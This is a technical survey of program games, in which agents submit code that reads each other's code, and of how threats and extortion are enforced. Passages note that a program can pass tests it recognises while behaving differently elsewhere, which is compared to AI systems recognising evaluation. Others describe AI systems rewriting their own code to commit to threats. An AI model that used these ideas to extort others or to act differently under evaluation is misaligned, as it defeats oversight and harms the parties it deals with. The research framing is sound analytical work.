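In the attack game, suppose player 2 is vulnerable with probability 90 percent and shielded with probability 10 percent. A vulnerable player 2 has the usual payoffs. A shielded player 2 gets 0 instead of −3 when attacked, so their threat point is 0 and they have no reason to accept −1. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both cases, and player 1 can't see whether player 2 is shielded.

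*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extended the result of Kalai and colleagues to Bayesian games. Players who make conditional commitments after learning their types can reach exactly the payoffs that are feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible.

Interim individual rationality adapts the threat point to hidden types. It requires the other players to have a single punishment that leaves every type of the offender with no more than that type would get by complying. In the example, an attack holds a vulnerable player 2 to −3 and a shielded one to 0. Player 1 could not push either payoff lower even if it knew player 2's type. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, call a punishment uniform when it is the worst possible for every type, and note that many models of auctions and oligopoly have one.

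Player 1's ignorance weakens the threat when no single punishment works against every possible player 2. Suppose each player 2 has one weak spot, where an attack leaves them with −3, and an attack anywhere else leaves them with 0. If player 1 has to guess among four equally likely places, refusing gives player 2 an average of −0.75, which is better than the −1 from complying, so the demand fails. With three places, refusing gives exactly −1 and the demand just holds.

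Incentive compatibility means that no type gains by passing for another. Forges's theorem requires this condition because nobody can check a player's type, so a vulnerable player 2 could submit the same program as a shielded one. Suppose player 1 demands an outcome that gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of −1 if player 2 is vulnerable. If player 2 is shielded, player 1 demands 2⅔ and leaves player 2 with 0, which is the most that a threat point of 0 allows. A vulnerable player 2 would then get −1 by being honest and 0 by claiming to be shielded, so the arrangement is not incentive compatible and no equilibrium can produce it.

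Player 1 can remove the incentive to lie by attacking with probability ⅓ whenever player 2 claims a shield. These attacks don't reduce the payoff of a shielded player 2. A vulnerable player 2 who claims a shield averages ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × (−3) = −1, the same as if it had been honest. The table compares this policy with two simpler demands.

| Player 1's policy | Vulnerable player 2 gets | Shielded player 2 gets | Player 1's average |
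|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 2⅔ and 0 from everybody | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Demand 3 and −1 from everybody; the shielded refuse | −1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Milder demand for claimed shields, with attacks a third of the time | −1 | 0 | 2.81 |

The third policy gives player 1 the highest payoff, but in about 3 percent of games it leads to an attack even though nobody has disobeyed. This never happens when the payoffs are known. If player 2 were vulnerable less than about 82 percent of the time, player 1 would do best with the mild demand, so doubt about whether player 2 is vulnerable can also lead player 1 to demand less.

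### Disclosure on condition

In Forges's model, players can't prove their types. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let each player's commitment device disclose verifiable proof of that player's type to some players and not others, depending on the other players' devices. They prove that outcomes then no longer have to be incentive compatible, and that players can reach exactly the payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. These include every Pareto-efficient outcome.

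The equilibrium works much like Tennenholtz's. If every device is the expected one, the devices disclose their owners' types to one another and play the demand. If one player submits a different device, the other devices still disclose types to one another, so they can choose a punishment based on those types. They disclose nothing to the deviator, because a deviator who knew their types might be able to prepare for the punishment.

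DiGiovanni and Clifton use an example about war to show why disclosure has to be conditional. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory worth 1, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Country 2's army is either weak or strong, and only country 2 knows which. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak army wins 30 percent of the time, a strong one wins 70 percent, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is below two thirds, its best offer is 0.2, which country 2 accepts only if it is weak. If country 2 is strong, it fights and gets 0.6 on average, while country 1 gets 0.2.

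A strong country 2 could let inspectors in, and country 1 would then raise its offer to 0.6. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in country 2's defences, and country 1 would gain by attacking it. Country 2 would end up with less than the 0.6 it expects from fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out and the war happens.

With a conditional device, country 2 can allow inspection on the condition that country 1's device offers a strong country 0.7 and does not exploit the weak point. The countries then avoid the war and get 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.2 and 0.6. Forges's theorem rules out this outcome because, without inspection, a weak country would claim to be strong and get 0.7 instead of 0.3.

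The weak point makes the condition necessary here. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), that a strong country without a weak point would gladly prove its strength. Country 1 would then conclude that any country that stayed silent was weak, so every type would be revealed, a process economists call unraveling.

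Conditional disclosure can help an extorter as well as a peacemaker. In the attack game, player 1 can now base its demand on what player 2 proves. If player 2 proves that they have a shield, player 1 demands 2⅔ for itself and leaves player 2 with 0. If player 2 proves that they don't, player 1 demands 3 and leaves player 2 with −1. Player 1 attacks anyone who proves neither. Both types of player 2 get the same payoffs as before, but player 1's average rises from 2.81 to 2.97 because it no longer has to attack shielded players to deter vulnerable ones from pretending to have a shield.

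### Programs that disclose without going in circles

The devices in the theorem recognise one another by identity, so they are as fragile as text-matching programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also built a program that responds to what the other programs do, extending Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot to players with hidden types.

The new program makes two decisions, and each depends on the same decisions by the others:

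- **Disclosure:** it discloses its owner's type to another player if that player's program discloses in return and plays its part in the demand, or in the punishment if somebody has deviated.
- **Action:** it plays its part in the demand if all the other programs disclose and play theirs, and otherwise punishes.

If every program followed only these rules, each would wait for the others to disclose first. Complying without a check doesn't solve this, because a program may need the others' types to work out what the demand requires.

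The solution uses random numbers that all the programs share, one for each level of simulation. A program can read the numbers for its own level and the next one down, but not which level it is on, so it can't detect whether it is being simulated. When a level's number is below ε, the programs on that level disclose unconditionally. When the next level's number is below ε, a program choosing an action checks only whether the others disclose, and it cuts off any program that tries to start another simulation during this check. The simulations therefore end when two numbers in a row are below ε. The programs on the levels above find that every program discloses and complies, so they do the same.

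With ε at 5 percent, it takes about 420 levels on average to get two such numbers in a row. The number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of levels, so in practice the programs would have to store and reuse results, as Cooper and colleagues' programs do.

The random stops also leave some violations unpunished, so the programs form only an approximate equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a deviator gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game. This bound is about 11 percent of the highest payoff when ε is 5 percent, and 2 percent when ε is 1 percent. Cutting off simulations also makes the program occasionally punish a player who would have cooperated but whose program needed to run another program first.

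A player's source code may also reveal their private information to anyone who reads it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other in full and report only the resulting actions and disclosures. If a copy tried to send out anything another agent's device had withheld, the box would delete its contents.

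### Programs that see only part of the code

Hidden code raises a different difficulty, because a program can't punish a refusal it doesn't detect. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's source code. The belief assigns a probability to every program the other player might have submitted, and it can depend on the program they actually submitted. If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the right program, the result is the ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the other player submits, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

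A player has undetectable deviations if they can always change what their program does without changing the belief the opponent's program receives. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief it might receive and any action in the base game, there must be a program that takes that action on receiving that belief and gives the opponent's program the same belief as the original would. Any group of programs that the opponent can't tell apart must therefore contain at least as many programs as there are actions, so at least three in the attack game.

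Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which nobody randomises have the same outcomes in the program game as in the base game. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium. Player 2 could work out the best reply to the action player 1's program takes and switch to an indistinguishable program that plays it. Player 1's program would receive the same belief as before and take the same action, so the switch would pay unless player 2's program was already playing a best reply. The same argument applies to player 1, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, the base game's equilibria carry over to the program game whatever the programs can see.

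When code is hidden, mutual defection is the only outcome of the attack game that remains an equilibrium. Player 1 can't enforce payoffs of 3 for itself and −1 for player 2, because player 2 would switch to a program that looks compliant but defects, and would get 0 instead. Mutual cooperation also fails, because either player could secretly defect and get 3 instead of 2. Hidden code therefore makes the one-line program's promise ineffective as well as its threat.

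If only player 2 has undetectable deviations, the proof shows only that player 2's action is a best reply, which in the attack game means defection. Player 1 can no longer extort player 2, but player 2 can still extort player 1 with a program that defects if player 1's program cooperates and attacks otherwise. Player 1 then gets −1 and player 2 gets 3. Player 1's program can't read the threat, so the equilibrium depends on player 1 expecting it.

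Testing a program without reading it may not help. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if player 1 sees only how player 2's program behaves on a set of test inputs, player 2 can change the program's behaviour on every other input without being detected. Tests, like simulations, deter violations only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

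### How often a threat must detect refusal

If code is only partly visible, a program might detect some refusals and miss others. Suppose player 1 demands payoffs of 3 for itself and −1 for player 2 in the attack game, and its program detects a refusal with probability d. If player 2 refuses by defecting, they get −3 when the program detects it and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of −3d. Complying gives −1, so the demand is enforceable only if −3d is at most −1, or d is at least one third.

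The demanding program that relies on simulation detects an outright refusal with probability 1 − ε, so it could deter such refusals only when ε was at most two thirds.

A milder demand can be enforced with less reliable detection. Suppose the demand is that player 2 always cooperate, and player 1's program cooperates with probability p if it detects no refusal. Player 2 gets 3p − 1 by complying and 3p by refusing undetected. The threshold is d = 1/(3p + 3) if the punishment is attack, and d = 1/(3p) if it is defection, as in the plain dilemma.

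| Player 1 cooperates with probability | Payoffs if player 2 complies | Detection needed if the punishment is defection | Detection needed if it is attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 2.6, 0.2 | 83% | 24% |
| 1/3 | 2.67, 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 2.8, −0.4 | not enforceable | 28% |
| 0 | 3, −1 | not enforceable | 33% |

A harsh punishment can make up for poor detection. An attack that the program carries out one time in three deters refusal as much as a guaranteed loss of one point.

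False alarms raise the detection rate that the threat requires. Suppose that player 1's program mistakes compliance for refusal with probability f. Player 2's average payoff from complying with the demand for 3 and −1 is then −1 − 2f, so d, the probability of detecting a refusal, must be at least (1 + 2f)/3. If f is 10 percent, the program must detect at least 40 percent of refusals. Player 1's average payoff from a compliant player 2 also falls from 3 to 2.5, because player 1 gets −2 when its program attacks.

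Player 1 would now prefer a program without the attack clause, as long as player 2 still complied. The demand can therefore hold only if player 2's program can read player 1's and complies only when it finds the clause.

### Experiments with partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency cooperation needs in the plain dilemma. Players choose from eight programs, including unconditional cooperators and defectors, DUPOC, CUPOD and several that test how the opponent treats other programs. Each program has a belief about which opponents it might be facing. It adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. Even DUPOC can then be exploited, because its actual opponent may not be one of the programs it has proved cooperative.

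The beliefs spread probability over the opponent's actual program and others similar to it. One version measures similarity by behaviour, counting the opponents against which two programs act differently. The other measures it by syntax, counting the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code. To compare the two, Duclaux and colleagues defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes on average. They varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at nine levels of caution, and calculated all the equilibria each time.

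For each level of caution from 0.5 upwards, full cooperation first appears as an equilibrium at a definite level of transparency and remains one at every higher level:

| Caution | Transparency needed, similarity of behaviour | Transparency needed, similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

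Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Even so, in simulations where the more successful programs spread, every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. Almost all populations below it ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations cycled and both players cooperated about 20 percent of the time.

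These clean thresholds hold if DUPOC can't prove within its limit that certain other searches fail, which depends on the unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If it can, cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but for cautious programs it also appears in some ranges of low transparency and then disappears again. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always preserves existing equilibria in other games. Their experiments include no action like the attack, so the thresholds apply to cooperation backed by the threat of defection, not to extortion.

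### Programs that see only how similar they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives each program a single number that measures how much it differs from its opponent. A simple program cooperates if this number is at most a threshold and otherwise defects. In the paper's main example, the number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

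If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and both programs always cooperate. If player 1 lowers their threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the gap becomes 0.1. Player 1's program then cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, and player 2's only if it is at most 0.9. In the plain dilemma, player 1 gains 0.2 by cooperating less but loses 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 because player 2 also cooperates less. Player 1's average falls from 2 to 1.9, so the original thresholds are an equilibrium.

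If the number is always the same, it carries no information, so only the base game's equilibria remain, as in the theorem about undetectable deviations. At the other extreme, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem that every individually rational outcome players can produce by randomising independently is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. This includes the outcome with payoffs 3 and −1 in the attack game. The measure can be as crude as 0 for exactly the intended pair of programs and 1 for any other pair, which hardly describes similarity in the ordinary sense.

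More natural measures of similarity favour equal outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games with additively separable payoffs, such as the plain dilemma. They require, among other things, that no program looks more similar to a given program than its own copy does. Then, for any equilibrium with unequal payoffs, there is another that makes at least one player better off and neither worse off, because the player who gets less could submit a copy of the other's program.

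The attack game isn't additively separable, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but copying still defeats the most obvious form of extortion. Suppose player 1's program defects against programs it counts as similar, including player 2's compliant program, and attacks all others. A copy of player 1's program must also count as similar, so if player 2 submits one, both programs defect and player 2 gets 0 instead of −1.

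Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks to play a more complex version of the dilemma, in which full cooperation pays each player −1 and mutual defection −5. When the networks simply took turns learning the best response to each other, the average payoff was about −5.3. In another 28 runs, the networks first trained to do well against their own copies and against random opponents. Of these runs, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.8. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

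## Which of the many equilibria gets played

In the attack game, programs can sustain mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and extortion by either player. Players who choose their programs independently may aim for different equilibria.

The demanding program defects if the other program will cooperate and attacks if it won't. If both players submit it, both programs attack and each player gets −4. This is below the threat point of −3 because neither program responds as well as it could.

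### Clashing demands

A player who is sure that the other will make a demand does better to give in. Let the yielding program cooperate with the demanding program and with its own copies, and defect against everything else. Choosing between the two programs is then a game in itself:

| | Yield | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Demand** | 3, −1 | −4, −4 |

These payoffs are those of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In two of the equilibria, one player demands and the other yields. The game is symmetric, so the payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other.

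In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random between the demanding program and the yielding program. If the other player demands with probability x, a player gets 3 − 7x on average by demanding and 2 − 3x by yielding. These are equal when x is one quarter, so each player demands with that probability and averages 1.25. In one game out of 16, both demand and get −4. No other program would do better, because the yielding program defects against it and the demanding program leaves it with at most −1.

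A milder punishment makes each clash less harmful but can make clashes more common. In the plain dilemma, a player could demand the split of 2.6 and 0.2, with defection as the punishment. If both players do this, both programs defect and each player gets 0. Giving in to a demand yields only 0.2 more than clashing, compared with three points more in the attack game. In the corresponding random equilibrium, each player therefore makes the demand three quarters of the time. More than half of all games end in a clash, and the average payoff is only 0.65.

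### The race to commit first

If player 2 can read player 1's program before choosing one, player 1 has the advantage. Player 2's best reply to the demanding program is to yield, so player 1 gets 3. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this advantage pushes some agents to commit as early as possible.

Kokotajlo describes agents that choose only by expected consequences, and ignore how their options came about, as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they care enough about the reputation this would earn them. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first largely controls what the other does.

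Which player is "first" here depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. If player 1 decides after learning that player 2 will always defect against the demanding program, player 1 won't make the demand, because it expects −2 from doing so. If player 2 decides after learning that player 1 will make the demand regardless, player 2 yields. The players of a program game submit their programs at the same time, so the race to be first takes place beforehand, while each is predicting what the other will submit.

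Agents that commit early may not know what others are committing to. Two drivers in Chicken may throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most that each side could hope for. When they meet years later, they end up at war, each believing that it is only defending itself.

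Both agents would be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other. One objection is that a sensible agent would foresee the danger of committing too early and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to hurry makes agents commit before they are wise enough to choose better.

Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a lasting commitment just by altering its own code, whereas people can rarely bind themselves so firmly. Such a system might also have less reason to care about its reputation. Kokotajlo offers these arguments tentatively and is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem.

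As a remedy, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence avoid simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment, so that the opponent's threats can't influence it. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the method might keep a small conflict between commitments from turning into a disaster. Even if the method works, it only keeps an agent from giving in to threats. Two agents that both avoid simulating each other can still both submit the demanding program.

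### Reasoning about reasoning

*My take on higher-order game theory* (Stiennon, 2021) sorts agents by how many levels of the other side's reasoning they take into account. A zeroth-order agent makes no prediction and picks the action with the best worst case. A first-order agent predicts the other's action and plays the best reply. A second-order agent expects the other to play a best reply and picks the action that exploits this. In Chicken, it drives straight because it knows that a first-order opponent will predict this and swerve. Stiennon remarks that beyond this level, Chicken turns into a commitment race.

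In the Prisoner's Dilemma, zeroth-order and first-order agents both defect. A second-order agent may cooperate, because it considers that its cooperation could make the other player more cooperative. With the payoffs of the plain dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 3. An agent therefore gains from raising its probability of cooperating if doing so raises the other player's probability by more than a third as much.

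A third-order agent can exploit this. Stiennon's example cooperates 51 percent as often as its opponent does. In the plain dilemma, an opponent who cooperates with probability q then gets 3 × 0.51q − q = 0.53q. The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, which gives it 0.53 and the third-order agent 2.49. Stiennon chose 51 percent for a dilemma in which the break-even point is one half. With the payoffs used here, 34 percent would be enough, and the opponent would get 0.02 and the third-order agent 2.66, which is close to the limit of what the threat of defection can enforce.

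The 51 percent agent is a milder version of the demanding program, and it also succeeds only against an opponent that gives in. If two of them meet, each has to cooperate 51 percent as often as the other, which is possible only if neither cooperates at all, so both get 0. The same happens against an opponent that cooperates exactly as often as the 51 percent agent. A player can therefore gain by reasoning one level further than its opponent, but both players can't do this to each other.

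Stiennon therefore also considers agents of equal order. An agent of any order uses its beliefs about the other agent's successor, which is one order lower, to produce its own successor of that lower order. To play a game, the two agents need beliefs consistent with each other's successors. They then draw successors at random and repeat the process until only ordinary actions remain. Two first-order agents that play best replies reach a Nash equilibrium this way.

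Stiennon expects suitable second-order agents to reach a Pareto optimum. The most obvious second-order agent doesn't reach one when it plays a copy of itself. Stiennon promised a later post constructing one that does, and describes the whole framework as unfinished. Even if that construction works, it would not rule out extortion. In the attack game, the outcome with payoffs 3 and −1 is as much a Pareto optimum as mutual cooperation, because any change that helps player 2 hurts player 1.

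### Using mistakes to choose between equilibria

Most research on program games uses no solution concept stricter than Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers clearly want equilibria that are good and that don't depend on the spacing in the source code, but that they rarely define these properties formally. A game theorist who visited the poster on simulation-based programs at a conference found this strange. It isn't clear what the definition should require. Oesterheld could not say in general how severely a program should respond if the other player cooperates 95 percent of the time instead of always.

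Kosoy's *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (2015) was an early attempt at a stricter definition. Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's idea, from the 1980s, that rational players who know they reason alike should cooperate. Kosoy wanted to extend it to all games, including those in which the players' positions differ.

The starting point is a family of text-matching programs, each of which cooperates with probability p if the other program's text begins with its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of the same program form an equilibrium for any p. In the plain dilemma, each player has an average payoff of 2p, so at p = 0.1 the players are stuck at 0.2 each, even though both would prefer a higher p.

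Kosoy describes such a program as an infinite tower of threats. The first threat is to defect against anyone who doesn't cooperate with probability p. The second is to defect against anyone who doesn't make the first, the third is to defect against anyone who doesn't make the second, and so on. If the tower had a top, nobody would have a reason to make the highest threat, and the threats below it would collapse one after another.

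To separate stable equilibria from unstable ones, Kosoy supposes that players make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A player chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to

exp(u/T),

where u is the strategy's average payoff and T is a "temperature" that controls how common mistakes are. In the plain dilemma without programs, defecting always pays one point more than cooperating. At a temperature of 1, a player cooperates by mistake 27 percent of the time. At 0.2, this falls to 0.7 percent. Kosoy keeps only the equilibria that players can approach as the temperature falls to zero.

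Kosoy believes that mutual unconditional defection fails this test. Against an unconditional defector, many programs earn the same 0, including some that would cooperate with a cooperative partner. These programs do better than unconditional defection if the other player occasionally submits a cooperative program by mistake. But the text-matching programs pass the test for every p above zero, so the test alone doesn't remove the bad equilibria.

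The other half of the proposal limits the tower to a fixed number of levels. At level 1, a player submits a rule for responding to the other player's action, which may use m coin flips. Kosoy has the two rules respond to each other repeatedly and takes the long-run average as their joint behavior. At level 2, a player submits a rule for responding to level-1 rules, and so on.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma at level 1, Kosoy conjectures that only one kind of rule survives the test when m is large. It always cooperates in response to cooperation, and it cooperates in response to defection with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a thousand for ten coin flips. Two players with such rules may begin by defecting, but eventually both cooperate, and from then on they always do. The ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld published three years later, behaves the same way.

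The conjecture depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. Kosoy notes that it fails if the payoff for mutual cooperation is lower than the average of the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. In the plain dilemma that average is 1 and the payoff for mutual cooperation is 2, so this problem doesn't arise. Kosoy had no proof of the conjecture and left open whether higher levels always lead to Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the comments, Paul Christiano asked whether the test differs from proper equilibrium, an older concept that also makes mistakes rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff. Kosoy thought the two might well be the same at zero temperature.

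### Whether costly threats are stable

Allowing occasional mistakes also tests extortion in the attack game. Suppose player 1 submits the demanding program and player 2 submits one that always cooperates. The payoffs are 3 and −1, and the attack never happens. Player 1 would also get 3 from a program that always defects, so it loses nothing by dropping the threat. Player 2 would then do better to refuse, since defecting raises its payoff from −1 to 0.

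The yielding program based on proof search has the same weakness. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program defects, so it yields to an unconditional defector as well as to the demanding program. Any program that looks only at what the other program does in the actual game treats the two alike, because the threat concerns what would happen in a different case.

If opponents sometimes submit something unexpected, keeping the threat lowers player 1's average payoff. Suppose player 2 submits a program that always cooperates with probability 0.95, and otherwise one that always defects. The demanding program attacks the defectors and averages 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 2 = 2.75, while a program that always defects averages 2.85. Player 1 does better without the threat however small the chance of meeting a defector is, as long as it isn't zero.

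A threat to defect doesn't have this problem. Defecting is the best reply to a defector, so a program that punishes by defecting loses nothing when it meets one unexpectedly. This favours backing cooperation with a threat to defect rather than a threat to attack, as long as the partner's program doesn't require the harsher threat.

But player 2's program may also check for the threat. The table compares four programs that player 2 could submit, with player 1's payoff listed first.

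| Player 2's program | Player 1 keeps the threat | Player 1 always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Cooperates if refusing would bring an attack, otherwise defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Always defects | −2, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperates if player 1's text is exactly as expected, otherwise attacks | 3, −1 | −3, −2 |

The second program gives in to a real attacker but not to a player who merely defects. For player 2, it is at least as good as always cooperating, and better whenever player 1 has dropped the threat. But player 1 now gets 0 instead of 3 by dropping the threat, and so has a reason to keep it.

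Keeping the threat gains Player 1 three points against each unexpected program that checks for it and loses two against each that always defects. Player 1 therefore does better to keep it if there are more than two programs that check for every three that always defect.

Exact text comparison supports extortion even more firmly. If player 2's program attacks whenever player 1's program differs at all from the expected text, player 1 loses six points by deleting the threat. Rare surprises can't outweigh that loss, which is also why Kosoy's text-matching programs passed the test at every value of p.

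Making mistakes rarer when they lose more points doesn't remove extortion either. Suppose player 1 can only keep or drop the threat, and player 2 can submit only one of the first three programs in the table. While player 1 keeps the threat, player 2 loses two points by refusing, and the two programs that give in do equally well. At a temperature of 0.2, player 2 submits the checking program about 22,000 times as often as the one that refuses. Player 1 averages about 3 by keeping the threat and 1.5 by dropping it, so the threat survives as the temperature falls to zero.

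Mistakes thus undermine extortion when the victim's program looks only at behaviour and refusals are the main unexpected behaviour, but not when the program checks for the threat or compares texts. Kosoy made a related point about the more common trembling-hand test, which requires an equilibrium to survive only some pattern of small mistakes. Somebody defending a bad equilibrium can usually find a pattern that stabilises it.

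### Populations of programs

Duclaux and colleagues also studied their eight programs for the plain dilemma under full transparency, to see which equilibria exist and which a population reaches. Four of the eight run the opponent against simple test programs. One, TitForTatBot, runs the opponent against an unconditional cooperator and copies the result. Another, OBot, cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both the unconditional cooperator and the unconditional defector.

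Players may choose among the eight at random. Duclaux and colleagues found 21 extreme equilibria, which are the corner points from which all the others can be built by mixing. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Probability of mutual cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

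DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player must submit it with probability at least 1/9. A small share of punishers can protect a large share of programs that never punish. In the equilibrium with the least DUPOC, each player submits the unconditional cooperator with probability 2/3, TitForTatBot with probability 2/9 and DUPOC with probability 1/9. An unconditional defector would get 3 from the unconditional cooperator and nothing from the other two, so it would average exactly 2, which is what mutual cooperation pays. OBot would also average exactly 2, because it exploits TitForTatBot, cooperates with the unconditional cooperator and gets nothing from DUPOC. With any less DUPOC, one of these two programs would average more than 2.

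Duclaux and colleagues then simulated 1,000 populations in which the more successful programs spread, each with random starting shares. All of them ended in full cooperation. TitForTatBot, DUPOC and the unconditional cooperator all survived in 955 populations, and DUPOC was the only survivor in eight.

The result held up fairly well under changed assumptions. When DUPOC was assumed to be able to prove that certain other searches fail, 95.9 percent of populations reached full cooperation. Whether it can prove this depends on the open problem about the length of proofs. In a separate test, adding two programs that each single out one proof-based program for defection lowered the figure to 97.5 percent. One of them cooperates with everybody except DUPOC, so an unconditional defector earns 3 points against it and DUPOC earns nothing. Once DUPOC is rare in a population of defectors, it recovers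 very slowly. Adding two more proof-based programs to the library returned the figure to 100 percent.

None of the eight programs can demand an unequal split. All of them are deterministic, so a program can't offer to cooperate 40 percent of the time in return for full cooperation. The only unequal result possible in a single match gives one program 3 and the other −1, and the threat of defection can't enforce it. DUPOC gets 3 from CUPOD, though CUPOD's owner has nothing to fear from refusing. The simulations therefore show cooperation prevailing over defection and simple exploitation, but not whether fair demands prevail over extortionate ones.

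A rough calculation suggests that in the attack game, demanding programs would be kept out of such a population if just over 20 percent of its members refused to give in. Suppose everyone cooperates with everyone else, but a share y of the programs would give in to an attacker, while the rest are DUPOC and would defect. A rare demanding program gets 3 from the first kind and −2 from the second, so it averages 5y − 2. That exceeds the 2 points everybody else earns only if y is above 80 percent.

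However, nothing in particular keeps that minority in place. As long as no program makes demands, refusing and yielding programs both earn 2, and their shares can drift. When a demanding program appears, those that refuse it get −3 and those that yield get −1, so refusing helps protect the population but leaves the refuser worse off than yielding would. If only demanding and yielding programs remained, the population would settle at one quarter demanding, as in the random equilibrium of the game between them.

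### Programs that learn their parameters

Modern AI systems usually acquire their behaviour by adjusting numerical parameters, not by selecting from a list of programs. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, built a version of the program game to match. Each player chooses a number θ, and each player's behaviour depends on both numbers. In the simplest version, player 1 cooperates with probability

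p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Player 2's probability has the same form with the numbers exchanged. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter. If γ is zero, neither player responds to the other at all.

The players start near θ = 0, where each cooperates about half the time, and repeatedly adjust their own parameters in whichever direction raises their own payoff. Todorov and colleagues proved that they begin to move towards cooperation exactly when γ is above a threshold, which is one third for the payoffs of the plain dilemma. When a player raises θ slightly, it cooperates more, which lowers its payoff by 1 per unit of probability. The other player's probability of cooperating rises by γ times as much, which raises the first player's payoff by 3γ. The gain exceeds the loss when γ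 is above one third, the same threshold that limits the 51 percent agent.

Players can move towards cooperation even when full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues test whether it is one by holding one player at the most cooperative value allowed, 5, and checking every value the other could choose. In a dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, full cooperation is an equilibrium at a coupling of 1.5. It isn't at 0.7, even though that is well above the game's threshold of 3/7, because a player can gain about one point by deviating.

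The same happens in the plain dilemma. With a coupling of 0.7, a player who lowers θ from 5 to −4.5 cooperates only 27 percent of the time, but the other player still cooperates 86 percent, so the deviator's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.32. A player who changes θ in small steps won't find this gain, because near full cooperation a slight reduction in θ hardly changes either player's behaviour.

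Todorov and colleagues also replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network and let the players learn how strongly to respond to each other. The outcome depended largely on where the network started. If it started with a coupling of 1.5, learning led to high joint payoffs. If it started with no response to either player's parameter, learning didn't reliably find cooperation, although the network could represent it.

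We can learn little from the model about unequal demands, because in the main analysis both players respond to each other with the same strength. If the strengths could differ, each player would want to respond only slightly and have the other respond strongly. Todorov and colleagues leave unequal responses to future work.

### Programs written by people and language models

Tournaments between people have produced some deception. Filan, who took part in one, said that many entrants cooperated if the opponent's program contained a particular piece of text that amounted to an offer of cooperation. A program can easily fool this test by including the text and defecting anyway. Oesterheld recalled that the winner of an earlier tournament had done something like this.

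Entrants in Filan's tournament could each submit up to three programs, and there was a betting market on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan would have been to submit programs that cooperated with one chosen favourite and defected against everyone else, and to bet on that favourite. The entrants' incentives therefore differed from the payoffs of the game their programs played.

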